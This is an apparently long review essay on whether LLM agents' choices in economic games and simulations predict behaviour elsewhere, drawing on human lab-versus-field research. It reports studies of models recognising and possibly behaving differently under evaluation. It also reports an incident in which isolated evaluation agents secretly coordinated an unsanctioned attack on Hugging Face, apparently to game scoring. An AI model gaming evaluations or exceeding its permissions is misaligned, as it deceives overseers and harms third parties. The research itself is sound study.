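In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) varied what models were told about their role in an experiment. They used the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to end the game by taking 75% of a growing sum and leaving the other player 25%. The sum starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn, so the first player can take 30 and leave 10 at the first decision, and the second player can take 180 and leave 60 at the sixth and last. If the second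 player passes at that point, both get nothing in the "zero-end" version and equal shares in the "fair-end" version.

A selfish second player takes the 180 in both versions, so a selfish first player takes 150 at the fifth decision instead of passing and getting 60. By backward induction, the first player should take 30 immediately, although both would earn more if they reached the sixth decision.

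The "blinded" prompt told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural experiment and should make the choice it most preferred. The "unblinded" prompt told it that it was an expert in predicting human decisions and asked what a participant would choose. Neither prompt named the game. Researchers unblind the prompt because a model that doesn't know the purpose of an experiment has to guess the missing context, and may guess differently in different conditions.

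Saponara and colleagues tested eight models with reasoning turned off and compared them with 326 people. Behaviour depended more on the model than on the type of prompt or the ending. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 9B and GPT-5.4 Nano took the money almost every time at most decisions. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, even at the last decision, where it gave up 180 points for a smaller, equal share. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took the money from the third decision on. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have corrected a tendency to please users, but they could not test this in their experiment.

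Both prompts described the task as an experiment. They differed in whether the model chose for itself or predicted someone else's choice, so the small effect of the prompt does not show that recognising a test makes no difference. A test of evaluation awareness would need a third version, in which the same payoffs arise in what looks like ordinary work.

Some of the apparent selfishness may also come from confusion. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B scored below 23% on the comprehension test from the human experiment, while most of the other models scored above 97%.

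The researchers then gave the models profiles of people's social value orientation (SVO), which is the weight someone gives to another person's outcomes relative to their own. The SVO task has six items, each with nine ways to allocate points between oneself and another person. The score is an angle:

SVO = arctan[(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)]

Someone whose choices average 83 points for themselves and 73 for the other person scores about 35°, which counts as prosocial. Someone who averages 92.5 and 55.8 scores about 8°, which counts as individualistic. Both scores were common among the human participants.

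Each prompt listed the six choices from one of 56 human profiles, gave the score and a label for it, and told the model to act accordingly. Saponara and colleagues weighted the results by how common each profile was. The average gap between the models' and people's probabilities of taking shrank by 36% in the fair-end game and 25% in the zero-end game. Models given more prosocial profiles generally passed more often, except at the last decision of the zero-end game, where passing would have left both players with nothing.

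So the models could choose moves that suited a description of someone's preferences, which is useful for simulating people. But even with the profiles, only two of the eight models came closer to human behaviour in the zero-end game than an agent that chose at random. The moves they made with the profiles also aren't evidence of their own preferences, because the prompt told them which preferences to have.

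When the researchers gave the models the SVO task without a profile, the scores did not explain how the models played the centipede game. The scores also depended on the order of the options and, for some models, on the type of prompt. GPT-5.4 appeared selfish when it chose as a participant and prosocial when it predicted a participant's choice. A prompt change that has little effect in one game can therefore have a large effect in a closely related task.

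### A naming convention in a group of models

Contamination is a different problem in simulations, where researchers may claim that a group has developed a norm by itself. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) made this claim about a naming game. The program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five interactions, and their prompts described a game with one partner, not a group.

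With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter, and with three of them this happened by the fifteenth round. When agents could choose from the entire alphabet, they always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. But groups also favoured certain letters when the agents' first choices showed no significant preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and trace it to how agents responded to their memories. In a game with only M and Q, agents chose M 85% of the time after one history of failed matches, but chose Q only 45% of the time after the same history with the letters swapped.

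Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the program had a built-in rule that narrowed an agent's options after a match, which made agreement more likely. They also objected more broadly that the models might already know how such games end. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer models, though still many, predicted that the game would converge on one option. An observer who sees a group agree on a letter therefore can't tell whether the agents developed a convention or reproduced a published result.

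Barrie and Törnberg doubt that unusual labels would hide the game's structure. They suggest inventing a new game, but acknowledge that researchers would also have to learn something interesting about human behaviour from it.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the naming game and does not favour any letter. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a population, and the models always answered that it was one player. If agents had stuck with the first letter that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would not have agreed.

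They also pointed to results that memorising the game's ending does not easily explain. A minority committed to another letter could convert the whole group, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned an established letter without any such minority. But they conceded that contamination may prevent useful tests with the ultimatum game. In their own informal trials in early 2024, most models' explanations cited existing research as the basis for their choices.

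The reply makes a good case that the agents were not steering towards a group outcome they had read about, but it is less convincing about where their habits came from. In the two-letter game, agents repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. Both sides could be right if the agents learned these habits from papers on coordination games and repeated pairing then produced a consensus that no agent foresaw.

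Agents can also agree because they are copies of the same model. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, agents running on each of five models matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list. When he gave every agent its own shuffled list, the groups still agreed on a name, but they took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50, the earliest his program could detect a convention. Much of the instant agreement came from the order of the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so list order does not explain their result.

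A town whose residents all run on one model might likewise adopt a norm against theft because every agent already held it. The norm would then be evidence about the model but not about what the group worked out. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) makes the general point that a collective pattern does not identify the rule that produced it, and recommends changing the proposed cause and measuring the effect. Researchers could do this in the town by adding a committed minority, such as two agents that treat theft as acceptable, and seeing whether the others start to steal.

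### How often models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from 413 evaluations and 333 real uses, and asked them which were which. It measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can spot a test when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

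Developers' system cards, the reports they publish about new models, contain some evidence of unprompted suspicion. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate at which the model voiced suspicion rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a new model because it voiced suspicion too often for the results to be reliable.

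A model that never mentions a test may still have detected one. Heidari and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six open-weight models, and in all six it could distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the classifier's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The evaluation prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real chats, so the classifier may have partly detected differences in style.

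Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) increased and reduced test awareness by altering models' internal activity, and found that the effects differed between models. It studied safety, not generosity or restraint. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that LLM agents change their behaviour when told in the prompt that they are being observed.

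The closest evidence about prosocial choices is Jung and colleagues' finding that the reasoning models they tested cooperated more often in public. But those models may have been protecting their reputation with future partners, and a hidden evaluator gives them no such motive. It is unclear whether suspecting a test makes a model more generous. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. Researchers could find out by altering a model's awareness of being tested while it plays the dictator game or manages a fishery, much as Zhang and colleagues altered generosity.

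### Whether a richer world hides the test

One argument for rich simulations is that they protect well against memorised results, at least for events that their designers did not copy from existing research. A prompt about dividing $10 with a stranger is close to a textbook example, but no famous experiment covers what an agent should do when its neighbour burns down the library.

It is much weaker protection against evaluation awareness. Contrived details can reveal that a scenario is a test, and a simulated town such as Emergence World has many, including its currency and its arson tool. During a 2024 retrieval task, Claude 3 Opus wrote that a single odd sentence might have been inserted to test whether it was paying attention.

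Long simulations also give an agent more chances to become suspicious. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of suspecting a test at each step, it would have a 95% chance of suspecting one at least once in 300 steps. It could then store the suspicion in its memory or tell the other agents. Li and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, the best score for recognising tests was 0.95 on tasks in which models acted as agents and 0.83 overall. Those tasks were not simulated societies, but the result does not support the idea that longer, more active tests are harder to recognise.

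Researchers could search the logs of simulated societies for agents who say that their world is not real. Such remarks would be useful evidence of suspicion, but Heidari and colleagues' results suggest that a lack of them would not be good evidence that the agents suspect nothing.

Models also mistake real work for tests. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models classified real coding sessions as evaluations about half the time, though the question may have made them suspicious. If an agent behaves worse when it thinks that nothing is real, its behaviour in an obviously artificial town is still relevant to deployment, because it may also mistake a situation with real consequences for a simulation.

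## Whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour elsewhere

There is very little evidence on whether AI agents' behaviour in games predicts their behaviour elsewhere. If one model gives away twice as much as another in the dictator game, a company choosing between them would want to know whether the more generous model will also take less from a shared computing budget, or deal more fairly with another firm's agent. Economists have studied the same question in people since about 2000 by comparing what individuals do in games with what they do outside the laboratory, and the results are a reason for caution about models too.

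### Why people may act differently outside the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, argued that games can exaggerate how prosocial people are. They write a person's utility from an action a as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

where W is the utility from money and M is the moral cost or benefit of the action. The stakes, v, affect both parts. The moral part also depends on n, the strength of the social norm against the action, and s, how closely others are watching.

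Suppose keeping an extra $5 instead of sharing it causes someone discomfort worth $6 when an experimenter is watching, but only $3 when nobody is. This person shares the money in the laboratory and keeps it elsewhere, even though their preferences are the same. Levitt and List also argue that behaviour depends on the context of the decision and on who volunteers for experiments.

List's work with sports-card dealers suggests that behaviour in games may not predict behaviour elsewhere. In the laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards in return, although the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. At the show, dealers rewarded higher offers only when their reputation was at stake. When buyers could not have a card's quality checked, or were unlikely to return, the price they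 offered had little relationship to the quality they got.

Levitt and List describe a similar result from a British fruit farm, where one worker's high output reduced the others' pay. Workers limited their output to protect the others' pay only when they could monitor one another, so pure altruism can't explain their behaviour. In another study, people who had never given to certain charities gave them 60% of their money in a laboratory experiment. Someone who saw only the experiment would have expected them to be regular donors.

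Participants may also treat a game as something more familiar. When researchers ran a public goods game among the Orma, an African people, participants recognised its similarity to the *harambee*, a collection from households to build a school or road for the community, and they gave generously. Their contributions may have been good evidence of how they would give to the next *harambee*, but weaker evidence of how they would treat a stranger.

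### What the replies defend

The economist Colin Camerer wrote the best-known reply. According to *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* (Kessler and Vesterlund, 2015), he argued that these differences matter less than Levitt and List suggest, and that experimenters can change most of them to match a particular setting. He also argued that an experiment has to predict behaviour in a particular place if it informs a policy there, but not if it investigates general principles.

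Kessler and Vesterlund think behaviour outside the laboratory is relevant to the second purpose, because a general principle has to apply there too. They argue that most experiments aim to establish the direction of an effect, not its size. If anonymity reduces gifts by $3 in a laboratory and by 50 cents in the street, the direction has carried over even though the size has not. Levitt and List largely agree that directions are likely to generalise.

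The size of an effect carries over from a game to another setting only if it doesn't depend on anything else that differs between the two. The condition for the direction to carry over is weaker, since it requires only that none of those differences reverses the effect. But such reversals can happen. In experiments by Leibo and colleagues, the same factor encouraged cooperation between agents that gathered apples and discouraged it between agents that hunted.

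Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, compared the effects measured in parallel laboratory and field experiments. The rank correlation was high, at 0.73, though they warn that the way researchers choose such comparisons may have distorted it. *Do lab experiments misrepresent social preferences* reports that students who gave more in an unrelated donation were no more likely to take part in experiments, which is evidence against the worry that volunteers are unusually generous.

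These replies support a different kind of prediction from the one the company needs. Anonymity could reduce giving in every setting even if the people who give most in the laboratory are not the ones who give most in the street. Games could therefore be useful for testing whether a change to a system prompt makes agents more selfish, but still be poor at identifying which of two models is more generous at work.

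### Seven games and five encounters

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether games identify generous people. They recruited 363 people at the London School of Economics for three sessions in one week. In the first session, participants reported how often they had done each of 20 things, such as giving money to a charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game, each once and for real money. These games involved eight kinds of decision, though no participant made all eight.

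In the third session, the researchers gave participants an unrelated task as a pretext, paid them £30 in notes and coins, and let them leave one at a time. Outside, each participant met a research assistant who asked for one of five things.

| Request | People asked | Share who agreed or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Help carrying two light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| The loan of a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
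| Money for a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Money for an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Money for the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

People were fairly consistent across the games. About two-thirds of the correlations between game decisions were statistically significant, and some were above 0.4. But the games revealed almost nothing about what the same people did outside. With eight kinds of decision and five requests, there were 40 correlations to examine, and LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that only one was significant. None was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. (The 2015 paper counts 48 correlations, because it also combines the three requests for money into one measure.)

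Only one correlation was significant: 0.54, between the amount people sent in the trust game and the amount they gave to the children's charity. It was probably a coincidence, because about two of 40 unrelated pairs would be significant by chance at the usual threshold.

The samples were small, so the experiment could easily have missed weak relationships. If the true correlation were 0.14, a test with 59 people would detect it less than a fifth of the time. But if all 40 true correlations were that large, five or six should have been significant. Only one was, although the tests were not independent, so the difference may not mean much.

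The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier studies. In that meta-analysis, 39.7% of the reported correlations between behaviour in the laboratory and in the field were statistically significant, and the average correlation was 0.14, according to *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023).

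A correlation of 0.14 means that differences in the game account for about 2% of the variation in field behaviour. If we picked two people at random, the one who was more generous in the game would be more generous in the field about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds a relationship. Still, far more of the correlations were significant than the 5% we would expect by chance, so games may still predict some behaviour in the field.

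### Which behaviour a game should predict

Researchers can easily dismiss a null result by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, and can just as easily justify a positive result afterwards with an analogy. They have linked these games to behaviour as varied as fishing for shrimp, drinking beer and registering books in a library.

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to determine in advance what the games should predict. They reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals, used a language model to extend the review to more journals, and surveyed researchers who run such experiments. Of the 52 papers, 34 mentioned at least one real setting that the games should relate to. The most common were social and household interactions (32% of the 34 papers), political and social issues (26%), compensation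 and sanction schemes (24%), and charity (21%).

The three sources largely agreed on what the games should predict, but they could all be wrong. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla did not collect new data on whether people who are generous in games are generous elsewhere, so the agreement does not show whether they are. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla's list is more useful for judging earlier tests. Three of the five requests in the LSE experiment were for donations, which only a minority of these papers connect with the games. None of the eight trust-game papers that named a setting mentioned charity, which is another reason to doubt that the correlation of 0.54 was real.

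Wang and Navarro-Martinez made the dictator game more like the behaviour they wanted to predict. Their versions included up to three features of a real charity appeal: a recipient in need, money that the dictator had earned, and a face-to-face request. A few days after playing, participants left a second session with €15 in cash and met a woman collecting for charity in a university square. Some weeks later, they received an email with a link to information about volunteering.

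As the game came to resemble the appeal, its correlation with donations in the square rose sharply, but its correlation with interest in volunteering did not. The added features therefore improved predictions about one kind of act, but there is no sign that they made the game a better measure of general concern for others. Similarly, a developer who wants to know how an agent will share a computing budget might learn more from a short test about sharing one than from asking the agent to divide $10, but should not expect that test to predict how the agent negotiates.

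### Why a valid game might still correlate weakly

A single act in the street is weak evidence of what someone is like. A generous person may refuse to carry boxes because they are late for a train, and a less generous one may agree because they have nothing else to do.

Suppose that half of a population gives to charity collectors 60% of the time, the other half gives 40% of the time, and a game identifies without error which half each person belongs to. If researchers observe each person with one collector, the correlation between the game and giving is only 0.2. If they average each person's behaviour over 25 collectors, the correlation rises to about 0.71, even though the game is no more accurate.

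Noise in the game also weakens the correlation between behaviour in the game and behaviour elsewhere. The participants at LSE made each game decision once, and some would probably have chosen differently on another day. Psychologists can estimate how much this noise has weakened a correlation, but only if they know how reliable both measures are.

Behaviour outside the games may also vary too little between people for any test to distinguish them well, as when 88% agree to carry the boxes. Some acts also depend on motives the games were not designed to measure. Lending a phone to a stranger requires trusting them not to run off with it, and someone may refuse to give to an environmental charity because they prefer another cause.

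Noise in single acts is probably not the only reason the games predict other behaviour poorly. The questionnaire asked about 20 kinds of past behaviour, so one unusual day should have had little effect on the total score. Yet only three of the eight kinds of game decision correlated significantly with that score, and none of these correlations was above 0.2. People may misremember or exaggerate their good deeds, but the result suggests that the games would predict poorly even with better records of what people do.

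Levitt and List suggest two explanations for such inconsistency. There may be no general trait of caring about others, or people may not see every situation as a test of it. Someone might see a dictator game as a question of fairness but a charity collector as a nuisance. A value is supposed to guide choices across different situations, so a gift in one game is weak evidence of a value under either explanation.

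### What the evidence on models shows so far

A direct test would give the same models a one-shot game and a long simulation, and check whether the models that share more in the game also harm others less in the simulation. There appears to be no published test of this kind. The available studies compare one game with another, or a simulation with a short test based on the same situation.

Polachek and colleagues' averages for ten models allow a rough comparison of the dictator and ultimatum games. The rank correlation between what the models gave as dictators and what they offered as proposers in the ultimatum game is 0.45, where 1 would mean the same order in both games and 0 would mean no relationship. GPT-4 ranked first as a dictator and sixth as a proposer, while GPT-5.1 ranked fifth as a dictator and first as a proposer. The correlation is not statistically significant, since with only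 ten models it would have to be about 0.65. Models from the same company are also likely to resemble each other, so these ten provide less evidence than ten unrelated people would.

Even a high correlation between two games would not show that either predicts behaviour elsewhere. People in the LSE study were consistent across games, but their behaviour in the games did not predict how they responded to requests outside the lab.

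The fishing simulation of Piatti and colleagues comes closest to a successful prediction. The models' harvests in a short test were strongly correlated with how long their groups survived. But that test described the same shared resource as the simulation, so it resembles Wang and Navarro-Martinez's realistic version of the dictator game more than the ordinary one. The correlation may also depend on a few capable models, since eight of the 13 exhausted the resource within two months on average. A static test of knowledge can fail completely, as it did with the GPT-4o mini king in Borah's experiment.

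Researchers can reduce some kinds of noise more easily with models than with people, because they can run the same game hundreds of times. A weak correlation would then be harder to attribute to chance. Lack of variation between models is a more serious problem. If nearly every model gives $5 out of $10, the dictator game can't help predict which of them will overfish.

### When a model's judgements and gifts disagree

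A model's opinion of someone may not predict how it treats that person. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about "Person X", who learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery and concluded that the man was more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this conclusion as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent. In the main experiment, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on each seven-point scale, and Claude's was 1.

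In a pilot study, the models could also give Person X up to 30 cents of imaginary money. For comparison, another version of Person X had said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors.

| Model | Gift if Person X favoured the man | Gift if Person X judged them equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $0 | $0.15 |
| GPT-4o | $0.14 | $0.15 |

Claude gave less to the Person X who favoured the man, which matched its low rating of that person. People who played a similar game for real money also gave less to that person. GPT-4o's gifts hardly changed, although its ratings would have led a researcher to expect it to give less too.

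GPT-4o may have been consistent, because someone can think a remark is sexist and still believe the speaker deserves an equal share. It may also have split the money equally by default, as many models do. The two models differed only when they disapproved of something the recipient had done. They gave the same amount to the Person X they did not condemn, so they might look equally generous in an ordinary dictator game with an anonymous stranger.

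The word "hypocrisy" is more doubtful. Vitali and Banaji use it because the models condemned Person X for seeming to apply Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine background frequencies with new evidence, but applied it themselves when they estimated who was a doctor or a pilot. Yet in at least 99% of trials, the models put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at exactly zero. On that assumption, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, whether a man or a woman. The models therefore had a reason to call Person X's statement inaccurate without contradicting their own estimates. This doesn't affect the comparison between the ratings and the gifts.

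### What "the field" means for an AI agent

Researchers who study people can compare how they behave in a game with how they respond to a request for donations in a public square. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to the public square is deployment, where researchers could study its behaviour through logs of ordinary work, incident reports and realistic test tasks.

Logs of agents in use could solve the problem of judging an agent by a single act. If several agents share a daily limit on calls to a paid tool, the log may contain thousands of decisions about how much to use and how much to leave for the others. But the logs record the behaviour of a whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, its tools and its users. A company that wants a tough negotiator may choose a model with a reputation for toughness and then instruct it to bargain hard, so its logs would exaggerate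 the difference between that model and others. Companies may also have commercial reasons not to publish their logs.

Incident reports cover serious harms that are too rare to appear in a small sample of logs. They are hard to use for comparing models because they usually leave out how much work each model did without causing harm. Suppose one model causes 20 incidents in ten million tasks and another causes five in one million. The first has four times as many incidents but a lower rate, with two per million tasks compared to five. The reports also miss some harms because nobody noticed them, and a company that monitors its agents closely will notice more.

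Realistic tasks let researchers give every model the same instructions and opportunities. An experimenter could ask agents to complete ordinary programming work with a shared budget and measure how much they leave for each other. But a model may suspect that it is being tested, which is the counterpart of the scrutiny that Levitt and List describe, so researchers should check the results against logs where they can.

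Researchers need to look at groups as well as individual agents. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on a July evaluation of OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them had joined an unsanctioned attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this kind of coordination. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation would score them, so the harm they did is not straightforward evidence of hostility towards Hugging Face. It is unknown whether a simulation would have given any warning of the attack.

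## How to compare results from games and simulations

Suppose that one model gives away 40% of its money in a dictator game, and that five agents running on it fish a shared lake for 12 months without emptying it. Another model gives away 50%, but its agents empty the lake in the third month. These results can't show that generosity with money is unrelated to restraint at the lake, because the two tests differ in too many ways.

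### Why a gift and a survival time do not match

Games and simulations measure outcomes on different kinds of scale. A gift of 41% is only slightly larger than a gift of 40%, but survival time exaggerates small differences in behavior near the sustainable limit and hides large ones below it. At the lake described earlier, five agents can take 10 tons of fish each per month indefinitely, but if each takes 10.5 tons, the lake is empty in the fifth month. Agents that take only 5 tons each get the same survival time as those that take 10.

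It is better to compare what an agent gains with what the others lose. In the dictator game, a player who gives up $1 so that the recipient gets $1 puts at least as much weight on the recipient's dollar as on its own. In the city simulation, a resident who moved house gained 0.18 while the others lost 1.26. If it understood this, it gave the others' losses less than a seventh of the weight it gave its own gain. These weights are on the same scale, although the player in the dictator game could have been following a norm about sharing.

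The instructions also have to match, including their layout. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, described the same strategic, payoff-maximising character in prose and in a bulleted list. When two GPT-5.2 agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the list. The gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If a game uses prose and a simulation uses a list, the layout alone could explain a difference in a model's behaviour.

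Researchers should also use the same version of a model in both tests, because a new version can behave very differently. Bin Tareaf found that Qwen1.5 7B cooperated in 7% of rounds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in every round.

Results also depend on the program around the model. Wang and colleagues usually asked models to make 25 decisions one at a time, with the earlier exchanges still visible. When they put all 25 in a single prompt, the consistency of Llama 3.1 8B's choices about sharing fell from 0.968 to 0.756, where 1 is perfect. An agent with a long memory and a tool for running calculations is also a different system from the bare model that divided money in the dictator game, and the lake simulation requires arithmetic that the dictator game does not.

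### Agents, groups and runs

A gift is one agent's choice, but survival depends on what the whole group does. The lake can collapse because one agent took far too much or because all five took slightly too much.

Agents in the same run also influence each other, so their choices are not independent observations. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from differences between runs. If there are N agents in total and m in each run, then

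effective observations = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ten runs of ten agents and ρ = 0.5, this gives 100/5.5, or about 18 effective observations instead of 100. Putting 100 agents in each of the ten runs would raise the number only to about 20, while doing 100 runs of ten agents would raise it to about 182. When money is limited, it is usually better to add runs than to add agents to each run. Ye and colleagues did 30 runs per condition and counted each run as one observation. By that standard, Emergence World has only one observation per town, because it reports a single run for each, even though each run contains thousands of actions.

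Two groups may behave alike even when their members behave differently. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma on a network. In each round, a player chose to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to all its neighbours. The player earned 7 points from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. (Against a defector, cooperating therefore earned no less than defecting, unlike in the ordinary game.) One network was a grid where everyone had four neighbours, and the other was irregular, with 2 to 16 neighbours per player. In some versions, players' neighbours changed every round.

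The nine models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average on the grid was closest to people's. Like people, its agents cooperated less and less at first before levelling off, and cooperated about equally on both networks when their neighbours stayed the same. The table shows how often individuals cooperated, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

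| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The averages are fairly close, but in three of the four versions people varied much more than the agents did. This is not surprising, since all the agents ran on the same model with nearly the same prompt.

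The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and the line depended on whether they themselves had cooperated or defected. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' line after a defection sloped the opposite way from people's. After cooperating, the agents' chance of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. This difference fell to 25 points when the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random.

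The match between the averages is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had picked the model that matched best. They also told the agents that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected the agents' behaviour. The mismatch in individual behaviour still matters for comparing tests, because agents with the same cooperation rate can be following different strategies. Researchers should therefore record how each agent responds to others in both the game and the simulation, as well as the group's average.

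### Noisy tests and few models

Suppose that researchers have put both tests on sensible scales and want to know whether models that share more money also take fewer fish. As in studies of people, noise in either test weakens the observed correlation. If each test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects stable differences between models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the simulation)

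If the true correlation is 0.6 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.33. The game would then seem to explain 11% of the variance in the simulation results, when the underlying trait explains 36%.

Researchers can reverse this calculation if they know both reliabilities, but they often don't. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* notes that few studies of such tests evaluate both reliability and validity. The reliability estimates also have to cover changes in wording, not just repeats of one prompt.

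A small number of models is an even bigger obstacle. For n models, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds

t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the usual threshold for a two-sided test. With eight models, t is 2.45 and the correlation has to exceed about 0.71. A study that expected to observe 0.33 would reach that threshold only about one time in eight.

With only eight models, a correlation that is not significant is weak evidence that two measures are unrelated. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found a correlation of 0.16 between eight models' general capability and how well groups of agents running on them worked together, and concluded that capability does not predict cooperation. But an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.61 to 0.78, so there could be a strong relationship in either direction.

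Researchers would need about 70 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33. One of the larger comparisons, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), covers 25. Improving the tests would help more than adding a few models. If researchers used more runs and wordings to raise both reliabilities to 0.9, the observed correlation would be 0.54, and about 25 models would be enough.

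### A bridge from the game to the simulation

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by starting with a one-shot game and adding one feature of a simulation at a time. They would keep the models, stakes and instructions the same, and study how each model's behaviour changes with each addition.

For example, five agents could share a pool of 100 tokens, from which each may take up to 20. An agent earns 1 point for each token it takes, and every agent earns 0.4 points for each token left in the pool. Each additional token an agent takes raises its own score by 0.6 points and lowers the other four agents' combined score by 1.6. Each agent earns 20 points if everyone takes 20 tokens, but 40 if nobody takes any.

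| Version | What the researchers add | What else could now affect behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | Nothing | Norms, wording and understanding of the rules |
| Repetition | Twelve rounds, each with a new pool of 100 tokens | The expectation of later rounds |
| Memory | A record of what everyone took | Reciprocity, retaliation and reputation |
| Communication | A discussion before each round | Promises, persuasion and shared calculations |
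| Changing resource | A new pool of twice what was left, up to 100 tokens | Foresight |

In the last version, each agent can take up to a fifth of the pool. In every version, the outcome is the share of its permitted tokens that an agent leaves, so the scale stays the same. If that share falls sharply when the agents gain a memory, for instance, researchers would know to look for the cause in that change.

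Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of the memory step in *The Memory Curse*. They had seven models play four repeated games and varied how many earlier rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The agents mostly defected when they could see no earlier rounds, and most models cooperated much more when they could see two. With longer records, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. For example, GPT-OSS 20B cooperated in 92% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two earlier rounds, but in only 21% when it could see 80.

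Liu and colleagues then replaced the real record with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. This restored much of the cooperation, so the agents had been reacting to past defections and not just to a long prompt. A researcher comparing a game without memory to a simulation with a full record might mistake this reaction for a difference in values.

Adding a feature can also affect models and people in opposite ways. In human experiments, contributions to a public good rise when players can pay to punish each other. When Bin Tareaf added this option, final contributions fell for four of the nine models he could compare. Contributions fell furthest for the models that spent the most on punishment.

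### Controls for mistakes

An agent in the token game might take too much because it has misunderstood the rules. Wang and colleagues recommend comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks, but an agent can pass a written test and still fail to apply the rules when it plays. Researchers therefore also need a condition without a conflict of interest.

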